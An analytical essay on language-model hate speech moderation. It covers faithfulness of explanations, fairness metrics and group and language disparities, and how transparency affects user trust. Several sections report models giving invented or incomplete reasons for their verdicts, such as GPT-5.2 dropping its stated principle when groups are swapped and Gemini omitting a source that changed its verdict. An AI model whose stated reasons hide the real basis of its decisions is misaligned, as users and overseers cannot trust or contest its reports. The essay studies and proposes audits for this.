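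Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes directly detect that a stated reason is invented. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The researchers traced the model's computation and found cases where it had been given an answer and made up plausible reasoning to support it. The text showed no sign of this, and customers of a closed model cannot trace the computation to check.

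There is also evidence that explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure was

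gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

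However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men, which the stated principle would have ruled out.

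### A swap test for reasons

A reader with access to a language model could run the same kind of test on a moderation policy by submitting two versions of a post under the same policy, changing only the group the post names. If the verdict changes and neither stated reason mentions the group, the reasons are unfaithful, because they leave out the only difference between the versions. Each version needs several runs, since some models change their answers between attempts.

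A single pair can show that one stated reason was incomplete, but finding a pattern takes many pairs. Suppose a reader tests 200 posts about Muslims and the same posts about Methodists, and the verdict differs for 22 of them. In 18 pairs the model removes only the Muslim version, and in four only the Methodist one. If the group made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. If the stated reasons mention religion as a factor in only three of those 22 pairs, religion is systematically affecting the model's verdicts, but its reasons usually omit it.

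Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a test of this kind for hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a factor as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications with the same debt, it treated the debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

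Their method can also miss false denials. If a model writes that an applicant's background is irrelevant, the method counts the background as mentioned, even if it changed the decision. A reader checking moderation verdicts should therefore look at both whether the stated reason names the group and what it says about the group.

The closest test on hate speech, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), gave four recent models from Chinese developers 421 English sentence templates in September 2026, each filled in for seven groups. All four models were more than 95% accurate, averaged across hateful and harmless sentences. But one of them, Hy4 Preview, changed its verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates when the group changed. It missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups in the same sentences. For DeepSeek Flash, that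 gap was 4.4 points. MiniMax M3.1 Flash changed its verdict on less than 1% of the hateful templates.

Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", giving the reason that it was "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. The first reason would pass a test that only checked whether it mentioned gender. It fails a stricter test of whether it explains the different decisions, because the distinction between an individual and a group applies equally to both sentences. Hy4's reasons showed this contrast between individual and group in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Wang and Song identified these cases with fixed text patterns, so the count is approximate.

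They then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, but it didn't solve the problem. This directly supports Neumann and colleagues' point that a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes.

The same definition left out immigrants, and here Hy4 followed it closely. It missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. That reason was probably faithful, since the verdicts changed when the definition was added. The same model can therefore give faithful reasons for some verdicts and unfaithful ones for others.

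A verdict that changes with the group isn't always wrong. The claim that Jews secretly control the banks has a long antisemitic history, which the same claim about Methodists lacks. A good moderator might treat the two claims differently, but would give that history as the reason. Passing the test also proves little, because it covers only the factor that the reader changed. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) repeats a broader objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not the process that produced them.

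### Rules by the millions

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, offer an explanation of why a model's verdicts differ from the written policy. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a 50 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, but the researchers argue that language models do not enforce it that way. Instead, a model applies "rules by the millions", tiny unwritten rules that it learned in training and combines in ways nobody can trace.

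A test of Google's Gemini illustrates why a model's stated reason may not be its real reason. Gemini was given a short definition of hate speech and a statement that Jews own nearly all the major American television channels. It classified the statement as hate speech. It changed its verdict when "According to NYT" was added to the front, then classified the statement as hate speech again when it was attributed to Steve Bannon instead. None of the three explanations mentioned the source. Gemini's stated reason for clearing the newspaper version was that it did not express hatred or incite violence, which was just as true of the original.

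Keydar and colleagues call this behaviour systematic, but three prompts are too few to establish that. Nobody has found the "tiny rules" inside the model, so the phrase is best read as a metaphor for patterns spread across its weights. Older classifiers also learned unwritten patterns, but a language model's verdict comes with a policy and an explanation in ordinary English, which makes it easy to assume that the written rule decided the case. If a model exempts claims attributed to respectable newspapers and its explanation omits this, users cannot challenge the exemption as they could a written rule.

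### Whether a good justification is enough

Judges and human moderators also give reasons after the fact. A judge may reach a conclusion by intuition and then write an opinion to support it. A higher court examines whether the law and the facts support the opinion, not how the judge reached the conclusion. On this view, a platform owes its users a good justification, whether or not it was the real reason for the decision. Facebook took a similar position in an early Oversight Board case. As Keydar and colleagues report, it wanted the Board to consider the outcome of enforcement and not the method.

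For a single appeal, it usually makes little difference whether the model's stated reason is its real one. A commenter who knows which rule the site applied, to which words and about which group, can argue that the site misread a joke without knowing what happened inside the model. An editor can also check the stated reason against the policy, which nobody can do with a bare score such as 0.62.

The explanation has to be specific enough to check. *HateXScore* (2026) proposes ways to measure this, including whether an explanation quotes the relevant words and correctly identifies the targeted group. An explanation that copies the whole post gets no credit for quotation. Kath and colleagues report that models often sanitise offensive language when they explain it, so they may do badly on such measures. A notice that mentions only "inappropriate language about a group" gives the commenter almost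 nothing to dispute.

The comparison with courts is weaker when many decisions are involved. A judge's published reasons constrain later cases because lawyers can quote them and demand the same treatment. A model's stated reason doesn't constrain its next verdict in this way. GPT-5.2, for example, no longer applied its stated principle when the men and women were swapped. A site could remove accusations of theft against Christians and leave up identical ones against Muslims while giving a valid justification in every removal notice, and no reader could discover the pattern from a single notice.

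Platforms could hold a model to its stated reason to some extent, as judges are held to theirs. When a user appeals, the reviewer could replace the group in the post with another, run the model again, and check whether the original reason applies to both versions. If it does but the verdicts differ, the reviewer should disregard the explanation and decide the case afresh. This would take only a few extra queries per appeal, and a record of the mismatches would show which groups the written policy is failing.

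## What fairness requires and whether a closed model can show it

Changing the group named in a post and rerunning the model tests one kind of fairness, but people mean several things when they call moderation unfair. Some mean that the system's mistakes harm one group more than another, which is a complaint about outcomes. Others mean that the platform gave them no reason for its decision and no chance to contest it, which is a complaint about procedure. A site could answer every appeal carefully and still remove twice as many harmless posts by Black users as by white users.

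### Three definitions of a fair outcome

A system has equal error rates if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless posts about each group and misses the same share of hateful ones. For groups A and B, this means

P(flagged | harmless, A) = P(flagged | harmless, B)

P(missed | hateful, A) = P(missed | hateful, B)

It has equal precision if a flagged post is equally likely to be hateful whichever group it is about:

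P(hateful | flagged, A) = P(hateful | flagged, B)

It has counterfactual fairness if the verdict on a post stays the same when only the group changes.

These definitions conflict. Suppose a model removes 80% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones for both groups, so its error rates are equal. If 100 of 1,000 posts about group A are hateful, the model removes 80 hateful and 45 harmless posts, so 36% of its 125 removals are wrong. If 300 of 1,000 posts about group B are hateful, it removes 240 hateful and 35 harmless posts, so 13% of its 275 removals are wrong.

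In general, if a share *b* of the posts is hateful, the model catches a share *c* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then

share of removals that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*]

This share falls as *b* rises. So when *b* differs between the groups, a model that catches some hate can't have both equal error rates and equal precision unless it never flags a harmless post. To cut A's share of wrong removals to 13% while catching 80% of the hate, the site would have to lower its false positive rate for A to about 1.3%. It would then remove harmless posts about B nearly four times as often as harmless posts about A.

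On most platforms *b* is much smaller than in this example. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, about 96% of the same model's removals would be wrong.

Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with equal error rates. A model that flags every post containing a slur, and no others, gives the same result when "gay" is changed to "straight". But if 10% of harmless posts about gay people contain a reclaimed slur, and 1% of harmless posts about straight people contain any slur, the model's false positive rates for the two groups are 10% and 1%.

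The group may also be the author's. To judge a reclaimed slur properly, moderators have to treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that does this by estimating, from a tweet and its author's profile, how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+. Such a system deliberately gives up counterfactual fairness between authors, and a platform that used it would be guessing its users' sexuality. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the system did about as well as an ordinary classifier, so the guess brought no clear benefit.

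Equal error rates come closest to what users can reasonably demand. Someone who writes a harmless post about Muslims can't control how much hate other people write about Muslims, and shouldn't face a higher risk of removal because of it. Precision is more useful to a site deciding how many removals to recheck.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The best-known evidence of unequal errors concerns African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, so part of the bias came from the labels. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language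 Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias with all five.

Engineers can reduce this bias if they can retrain the model. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to recognise toxic language while disregarding signs of African American English. This substantially cut false positives on that dialect and barely affected overall performance. A site that rents a closed classifier cannot retrain it this way.

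Those classifiers are much older than the language models that platforms now use. But *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in reward models, which developers use to train language models to give answers that people prefer. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English, and they often favoured the mainstream version of a text. The study did not test moderation, so it remains uncertain how much this bias affects verdicts on posts.

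More recent evidence on reclaimed slurs comes from *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested Perspective and eight other systems, mostly from 2024 or earlier, on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or an insult for women. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the post's author belonged to the group. The systems' agreement with the majority view, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance. For the n-word, nearly all scores were negative.

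About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so labeling every use reclaimed would have been right that often. No system did better until the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open-weight model from Ai2, flagged every reclaimed use, although its makers designed it mainly to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

The people who judged the posts also disagreed. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 judges through AI research groups and did not present them as representative. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the insult for women. The systems also matched the majority judgement worst on the n-word and best on the insult for women. Some of what looks like worse treatment of Black users may therefore reflect a less settled standard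 for judging the n-word. Disagreement among the judges can't explain WildGuard's result, though, because a model that flags everything doesn't distinguish between the uses at all.

The 21 judges also said whether they would report each post if its author were an outsider. Perspective's scores generally matched those answers better than their answers for an author from the community, except for the insult for women. In effect, Perspective scored people who used their own community's words as if they were outsiders. Twitch's filter made a similar mistake when it blocked most of the empowering sentences in the 2025 audit.

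Rewriting the policy only partly helps. Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma, Google's open-weight moderation model, not to treat reclaimed language as a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A site that made this change would wrongly remove fewer posts but probably miss more abuse.

### Languages with little training data

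Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless posts that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, and on posts containing implicit hate. The table shows some results for the larger version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 moderation model from Alibaba.

| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 26.2% | 8.6% | 84% |
| **Spanish** | 30.5% | 9.3% | 81% |
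| **German** | 31.0% | 15.9% | 78% |
| **Arabic** | 28.7% | 63.4% | 59% |
| **Hindi in Latin script** | 19.9% | 77.1% | 54% |

The model misses most of the hate in Hindi and ranks hateful Hindi posts above harmless ones little better than chance, yet it would appear to treat Hindi speakers best if judged only by false positives. Individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the hateful and harmless Hindi posts, so the posts were not unusually hard.

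The gap between languages was wider in the large version of Qwen3Guard than in the small one. With the large version, AUC rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%. A platform that upgraded its model could therefore report a higher average AUC with no improvement in Hindi.

These error rates are higher than a site would see on ordinary posts, because the harmless posts were deliberately difficult and Qwen3Guard's main job is to screen requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety systems. But Tonneau and colleagues found a similar disparity in ordinary tweets in eight languages, and the models did particularly badly in the non-European ones. Even GPT-5.1, a newer model, caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones.

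Staffing adds to the disparity. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a model ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. With the moderator numbers X reported in 2023, this system meaningfully reduced users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese almost unmoderated.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua about why moderation tools do badly in these languages. The experts described specific faults, though not error rates. One company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Software that reduces words to their roots turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the model missed the abuse.

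Several of the experts also blamed platforms for withholding posts. In Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" (spots), but by 2022 they were using the title of a popular song. A researcher who wanted to study this change could get neither the old posts nor the new ones. Withholding posts makes it harder to check the existing tools for these languages and to build better ones.

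### The argument from secrecy

The case that closed moderation cannot be shown to be fair has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A moderation system should be demonstrably fair, and not merely fair in fact.
2. Demonstrating fairness requires error rates for each group, measured on real posts.
3. The owners of closed systems withhold these error rates.
4. Therefore, nobody outside can show that a closed system is fair.

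The conclusion is only about evidence. A closed system could treat every group equally well without outsiders being able to confirm it.

Users need a demonstration because they see only what happens to their own posts. A Muslim user whose harmless post is removed can't tell whether the site removes 5% of such posts or 50%, or whether it removes harmless posts by Christians less often. Platforms have relied for years on human moderators, who are also biased, without demonstrating that they were fair. This is a reason to measure human moderators too, rather than to exempt models. A platform could have a second panel recheck a sample of the moderators' decisions and compare the errors by group.

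A more serious objection is that outsiders can test a closed model's outcomes without the owner's help. Hartmann and colleagues found large gaps between groups this way, so outside tests can reveal unfairness. Passing them is much weaker evidence of fairness, because test posts differ from a site's real traffic. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% were merely offensive and targeted no protected group. If one community swears more in friendly conversation, a model could wrongly flag that community's posts more often on the site but show no gap on a curated test set.

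Testing on real posts takes a lot of labeling, though, because few of them are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of 240,000 tweets contained only 706 hateful ones, between 30 and 180 per language. That is too few to compare how often a system misses hate against each of several groups. False positive rates are much easier to measure because harmless posts are plentiful. A platform can find hateful posts more efficiently than an outsider by checking those its model scores highest, as long as it also samples some of the rest.

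Even with real posts, a gap between groups may be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%, with 100 posts in each. The highest and lowest measured error rates still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 800 posts in each language, the difference was 3.3 points. A platform that publishes such comparisons should therefore state how large a gap it would expect if its true error rate were the same in every language.

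None of this requires access to the model's weights. A platform could show that a closed model has equal error rates by publishing the rates for each group and letting an independent auditor check the sample and the labels. The objection that outcome tests are enough is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks fairness requires an open model, but not to the demand for evidence from real posts.

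Vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, largely do withhold these error rates. But the full figures depend on the threshold each platform sets and what it removes, so only the platform can produce them. A platform can withhold them as easily with an open-weight model as with a closed one.

Open models are biased too. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that two open classifiers flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of a collection of harmless queer slang. Publishing the weights didn't make either classifier fair, but it lets engineers try to retrain them, as Xia and colleagues did with their own classifier.

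The argument from secrecy therefore shows only that a platform withholding its group error rates has not supported its claim to be fair, whether its model is open or closed. It gives no reason to think that closed models are less fair than open ones.

### Whose definition of hate counts

Every error rate depends on someone's decision about which posts are hateful. A Kenyan researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Twitter had left up posts that set "us" against "them" to spread ethnic hatred. The researcher's team counted such posts as hate speech, so by their labels Twitter had made an error, though it may not have made one under Twitter's own definition.

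Labellers also judge words by how they are used in their own country. Another researcher complained that Perspective scored words by American standards. "Dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, while calling someone fat can be a compliment in parts of Africa. In India, a team that included feminist activists and survivors of harassment recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. The team also labelled "you are my sweetheart" as harassment, and said that the mostly male gig workers whom companies recruit would rate it as harmless.

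Labellers' beliefs also affect their decisions. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2022 research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A model trained on their labels would fail to protect Black users and wrongly remove their posts.

A system can even have equal error rates under an unfair definition. If a policy doesn't protect refugees, abuse of refugees counts as harmless, and leaving it up isn't counted as an error. A platform that reports its error rates should therefore also publish its definition and say who applied it. With a closed model, part of the definition may come from the vendor's labellers, working from instructions the platform has never seen. Kath and colleagues repeat another review's warning that the worldview reflected in one dominant model could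 shape moderation norms globally.

Asking the affected community doesn't always settle the matter, as the disagreement over reclaimed slurs shows. A majority vote among the six people who judged the n-word posts would give each post a label but hide how little they agreed. When informed people disagree this much, the fairness of a decision depends partly on how the platform made it.

### Fair procedure

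In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that moderation researchers focus too much on accuracy and should instead ask whether decisions are legitimate, meaning that a platform can justify its use of power and that users have reason to accept it. Judges also disagree about speech. By Huang's count, at least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over about 20 years.

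Huang's proposal depends on distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. In easy cases, where a post clearly does or doesn't break a rule, he thinks users should get a fast, correct decision from a system whose workings are public. He counts the distribution of errors as part of accuracy. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still trouble him if the remaining errors fell mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

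Missing context can make a case hard. An American might read "William is such a Cheesehead" as an affectionate remark about a fan of the Green Bay Packers, while a Dutch reader might recognise a slur from the Second World War. A case can also be hard because the rules are vague, conflict with each other or defeat their own purpose. Facebook's ban on child nudity, for example, led it to remove a famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. It later restored the photograph because of its historical importance. In hard cases, Huang thinks a platform owes users a well-reasoned justification and a chance to take part.

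He would therefore have ordinary classifiers handle clear categories such as copyright violations, and language models sort potentially difficult ones such as hate speech. Human moderators would decide hard cases and user appeals, with a language model supplying background and drafting the explanation. Experts would decide the most important cases. A platform could do all this with a closed model, and could show users it had done so by publishing its rules and recording who made each decision.

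The main weakness of this plan is that the sorting of cases into easy and hard can itself be biased. If a model is confident that a reclaimed slur is abuse, it will classify the post as an easy case, and the person who wrote it will lose the human attention that hard cases receive. Huang acknowledges that language models tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty doesn't always match human disagreement.

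The problem is worse with a closed model, because a platform may have to estimate the model's confidence by asking it how sure it is or by checking whether it repeats its answer. Chance and Chang gave the models each post three times and got almost identical reasons each time, though the models' verdicts barely matched the community's. A platform that treated this consistency as a sign that a case was easy would probably misclassify many reclaimed slurs.

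Huang could reply that an appeal would still bring the post to a person, but this doesn't help users who give up, or catch abuse that the model leaves up with high confidence and nobody reports. To find such mistakes, the platform could have people review a random sample of the cases that the model classified as easy, and compare the errors by group. Huang's procedure therefore depends on the same error rates that most owners of closed systems don't publish.

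## Whether transparency makes users trust moderation

Outsiders could use error rates for each group to judge how fair a moderation system is. Many people who call for transparency also hope that users will trust moderation if they can see how it works. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, point out that such calls often assume this effect. They add that a company can publish information for show, to fend off demands for real accountability.

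### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Users trust a site's moderation when they expect it to judge posts correctly and fairly. The moderation is trustworthy if it actually judges them that way, whether or not users believe it does. Acceptance concerns a single decision, so a commenter can accept that her joke broke a rule and still distrust the site, or reject one removal and still think the site usually judges posts correctly.

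*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what an AI system can reliably do. By that standard, more trust isn't always better, because a disclosure that raised trust in both accurate and inaccurate filters would make users of the inaccurate ones worse informed.

A site can disclose at least four things about a removal, and they can have quite different effects on users. For the comment about the cashiers, it could say that an AI model made the decision, or that the comment broke the rule against accusing people of dishonesty because of their religion. It could explain that "one of them" refers to two Muslim employees in the story. It could also publish how often its removals turn out to be wrong.

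The usual argument for transparency has four premises:

1. Users distrust moderation that they do not understand.
2. Disclosure helps them understand it.
3. Users who understand moderation trust it more.
4. Users who trust moderation behave better, and platforms become fairer.

### Confusion and suspicion

Many users don't understand why a platform acted against them. Suzor and colleagues analysed 380 reports that users sent to the advocacy site Onlinecensorship.org between 2015 and 2017. In 108 of them, the user wasn't sure which post or action had led the platform to act. Only half of the users were confident they understood the platform's decision, and more than half offered their own theory about the reason for it. One conservative blamed young Facebook staff raised on identity politics, while another user suspected male moderators who were hostile to feminists. About a quarter of users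 thought the platform had political motives.

People who write to a campaign site are probably angrier than most, but a survey on Reddit, a network of user-run forums, also found widespread confusion. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) questioned 907 users a few hours after they had a post removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

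These surveys don't show that confusion causes distrust. A user who sees nothing wrong with her post will probably find its removal both confusing and unfair, and her disagreement with the decision could explain both reactions.

People can also trust a system whose workings they can't see. For *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) ran an online experiment with 676 people, using posts about suicide and posts containing hate speech. They varied whether AI, a human or both had classified the post, and how much they disclosed about the process. On average, participants trusted AI as much as humans. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, trust depended on whether the mention of AI brought to mind accuracy and objectivity or an inability to judge nuance. People can differ in these views while understanding the system equally well, so a lack of understanding can't fully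 explain distrust.

### Feeling informed and judging correctly

A well-written explanation makes people feel better informed. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people charts explaining the output of AI systems, with and without commentary written by a language model. The commentary raised participants' sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The gain in understanding appeared to produce part of the gain in trust, which supports the third premise as well as the second.

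*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) comes closer to moderation because it studied software that flags fake reviews. Participants found a language model's written explanation much easier to understand than a version that only highlighted words in the review. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.29, and researchers conventionally consider 0.8 large.

Both experiments recorded how people felt about the explanations, and people can feel informed while being misled. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether people made correct decisions. They analysed results from 450 people in Germany who were asked to report illegal posts, including hate speech, through an interface modelled on Facebook's. Participants had to choose the law each post broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single law suggested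 by the AI, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. For each participant with AI help, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| Share of participants who chose the correct law | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **One suggestion with a rationale** | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| **Arguments for and against several laws** | 82.0% | 74.0% |

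When the AI was wrong, more than half of the people who saw one suggestion chose the wrong law. They did worst when the suggested law closely resembled the correct one. The arguments for and against helped many participants avoid this error, although the researchers had made the case for the wrong law stronger than the others. The small difference when the AI was right could be due to chance.

Which design is better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, the two designs give equal accuracy when

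0.867*a* + 0.46(1 − *a*) = 0.82*a* + 0.74(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* ≈ 0.86, so people would make fewer mistakes if they saw both sides when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Many hate speech models fall below that level on difficult posts. Seeing both sides also took longer, a median of 236 seconds against 204, and did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) proposes a measure for this problem:

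false trust = wrong answers that users judge correct / all answers that users judge correct

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. Without explanations, users believe 63 of the right verdicts and seven of the wrong ones, so false trust, the share of believed verdicts that are wrong, is 10%. With explanations, they believe 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Users now trust 90 verdicts instead of 70, but false trust has doubled to 20%. In the paper's experiment, explanations that argued only for the model's answer produced a very high rate of false trust. Explanations that gave arguments for and against the answer produced the lowest rate.

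An older experiment found the same danger with hate speech itself. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, a much earlier language model, write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was harmless. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets and the explanations. Reading an explanation led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. When GPT-3 answered a plain "why" question about harmless tweets, people found the false explanations more persuasive than the true ones, by 3.37 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Showing people both explanations reduced the risk of misleading them.

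Newer models write better, so their mistakes may be harder to spot. A removal notice could reduce this danger by including the best argument against the removal as well as the argument for it. For the comment about the cashiers, the notice might include the possibility that the commenter was mocking people who suspect Muslims. A commenter who meant that would then know what to argue on appeal.

### Disclosures that lower trust

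Some disclosures should lower trust. If a platform reveals that one in three of its hate speech removals is a mistake, users who thought it rarely made mistakes should trust it less. If they do, the disclosure has worked, because their trust better matches the platform's accuracy. A platform that judged transparency only by its effect on trust would have a reason to hide its error rate.

Disclosing the use of AI can also lower trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI lost trust because their work seemed less legitimate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research in which readers found news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they rated them accurate and fair. These findings may not apply to moderation, because readers expect a journalist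 to write the news, while many users probably already assume that a large platform moderates with software.

In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) tested whether trust in moderation depends on who is named as the moderator. Participants spent two days on a simulated social network, where they saw a harassing comment between two other users. The network attributed its moderation to an automated system, to other users or to nobody. This attribution made little difference to trust when the comment was plainly harassment. When the comment was ambiguous, people trusted the AI's decision less and doubted whether the moderation system was accountable, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*.

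This reaction looks sensible, given how badly many models handle implicit hate. But the participants had not seen the system's error rates, so they were relying on a general suspicion of machines, which would also count against a model that handled ambiguous comments well. They were also bystanders, with less at stake than someone whose own comment had been removed.

Too much detail in an explanation can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec reported a field experiment in which students received grades from their peers through an online system. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. A more detailed explanation lowered their trust again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at every level of detail. Grading differs from moderation, but in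 both, the people who dislike the result want an explanation most.

Some people who lose a dispute will reject any explanation. One user in Suzor and colleagues' collection lost a Twitter account after discussing Pizzagate, a debunked conspiracy theory about child abuse. The user took the suspension as proof of a cover-up and wrote, "I wear my Twitter suspensions like badges of honor." *Human vs. Machine*, a research summary from Unitary, which sells moderation software, describes a study in which whether people found the process legitimate depended most on whether they agreed with the decision. A platform may therefore win more acceptance by making fewer mistakes than by explaining its decisions better.

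Evidence seems to help more than technical detail. In *Explainable moderation in multiplayer games* (2026), players assessed six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Methods from explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable, brought only minor benefits over the best explanation already in use. Players' sense of fairness depended most on whether the explanation contained evidence. A news site could provide such evidence by quoting the words that broke the rule.

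Citing a rule without explaining how the post broke it can backfire. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which sending users to general community guidelines made a removal seem less fair. Users given only a page of rules must guess which one they broke, and may see the response as an attempt to end the conversation.

In Molina and Sundar's experiment, participants trusted the AI more when they could give it feedback, because they felt more in control. Whether that trust is deserved depends on what the platform does with the feedback. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* warns that badly designed transparency can create an illusion of control. For example, a button for reporting wrong decisions could raise trust even if nobody reads the reports and no decisions are corrected.

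The effect of transparency may also depend on who moderates. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that trust tended to rise with transparency when private organisations moderated health advice, but found no significant relationship when the moderator served the public interest. The paper suggests that British people already trust public services such as the National Health Service. If so, transparency matters most where people distrust the moderator's motives, as many do with large platforms.

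### Explanations and later behaviour

The main evidence on the fourth premise, which concerns user behavior, comes from Reddit. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to link removal explanations to what users did next. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

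*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that seeing moderation explanations addressed to others significantly affected observers' behaviour. This is an argument for posting explanations publicly where doing so wouldn't humiliate anyone.

This research observed existing forums and did not assign explanations at random, so other differences may account for some of the effect. Forums that explain removals may also have clearer rules and more patient moderators. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when they think the user made an honest mistake, and such users would probably have done better even without an explanation.

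If explanations reduce rule-breaking, they may do so without raising trust. A user who learns that a forum bans unsourced posts can add a source next time and still think the moderators petty. Explanations may work mainly by teaching the rules. That would justify giving them, but it wouldn't support the claim that trust improves conduct.

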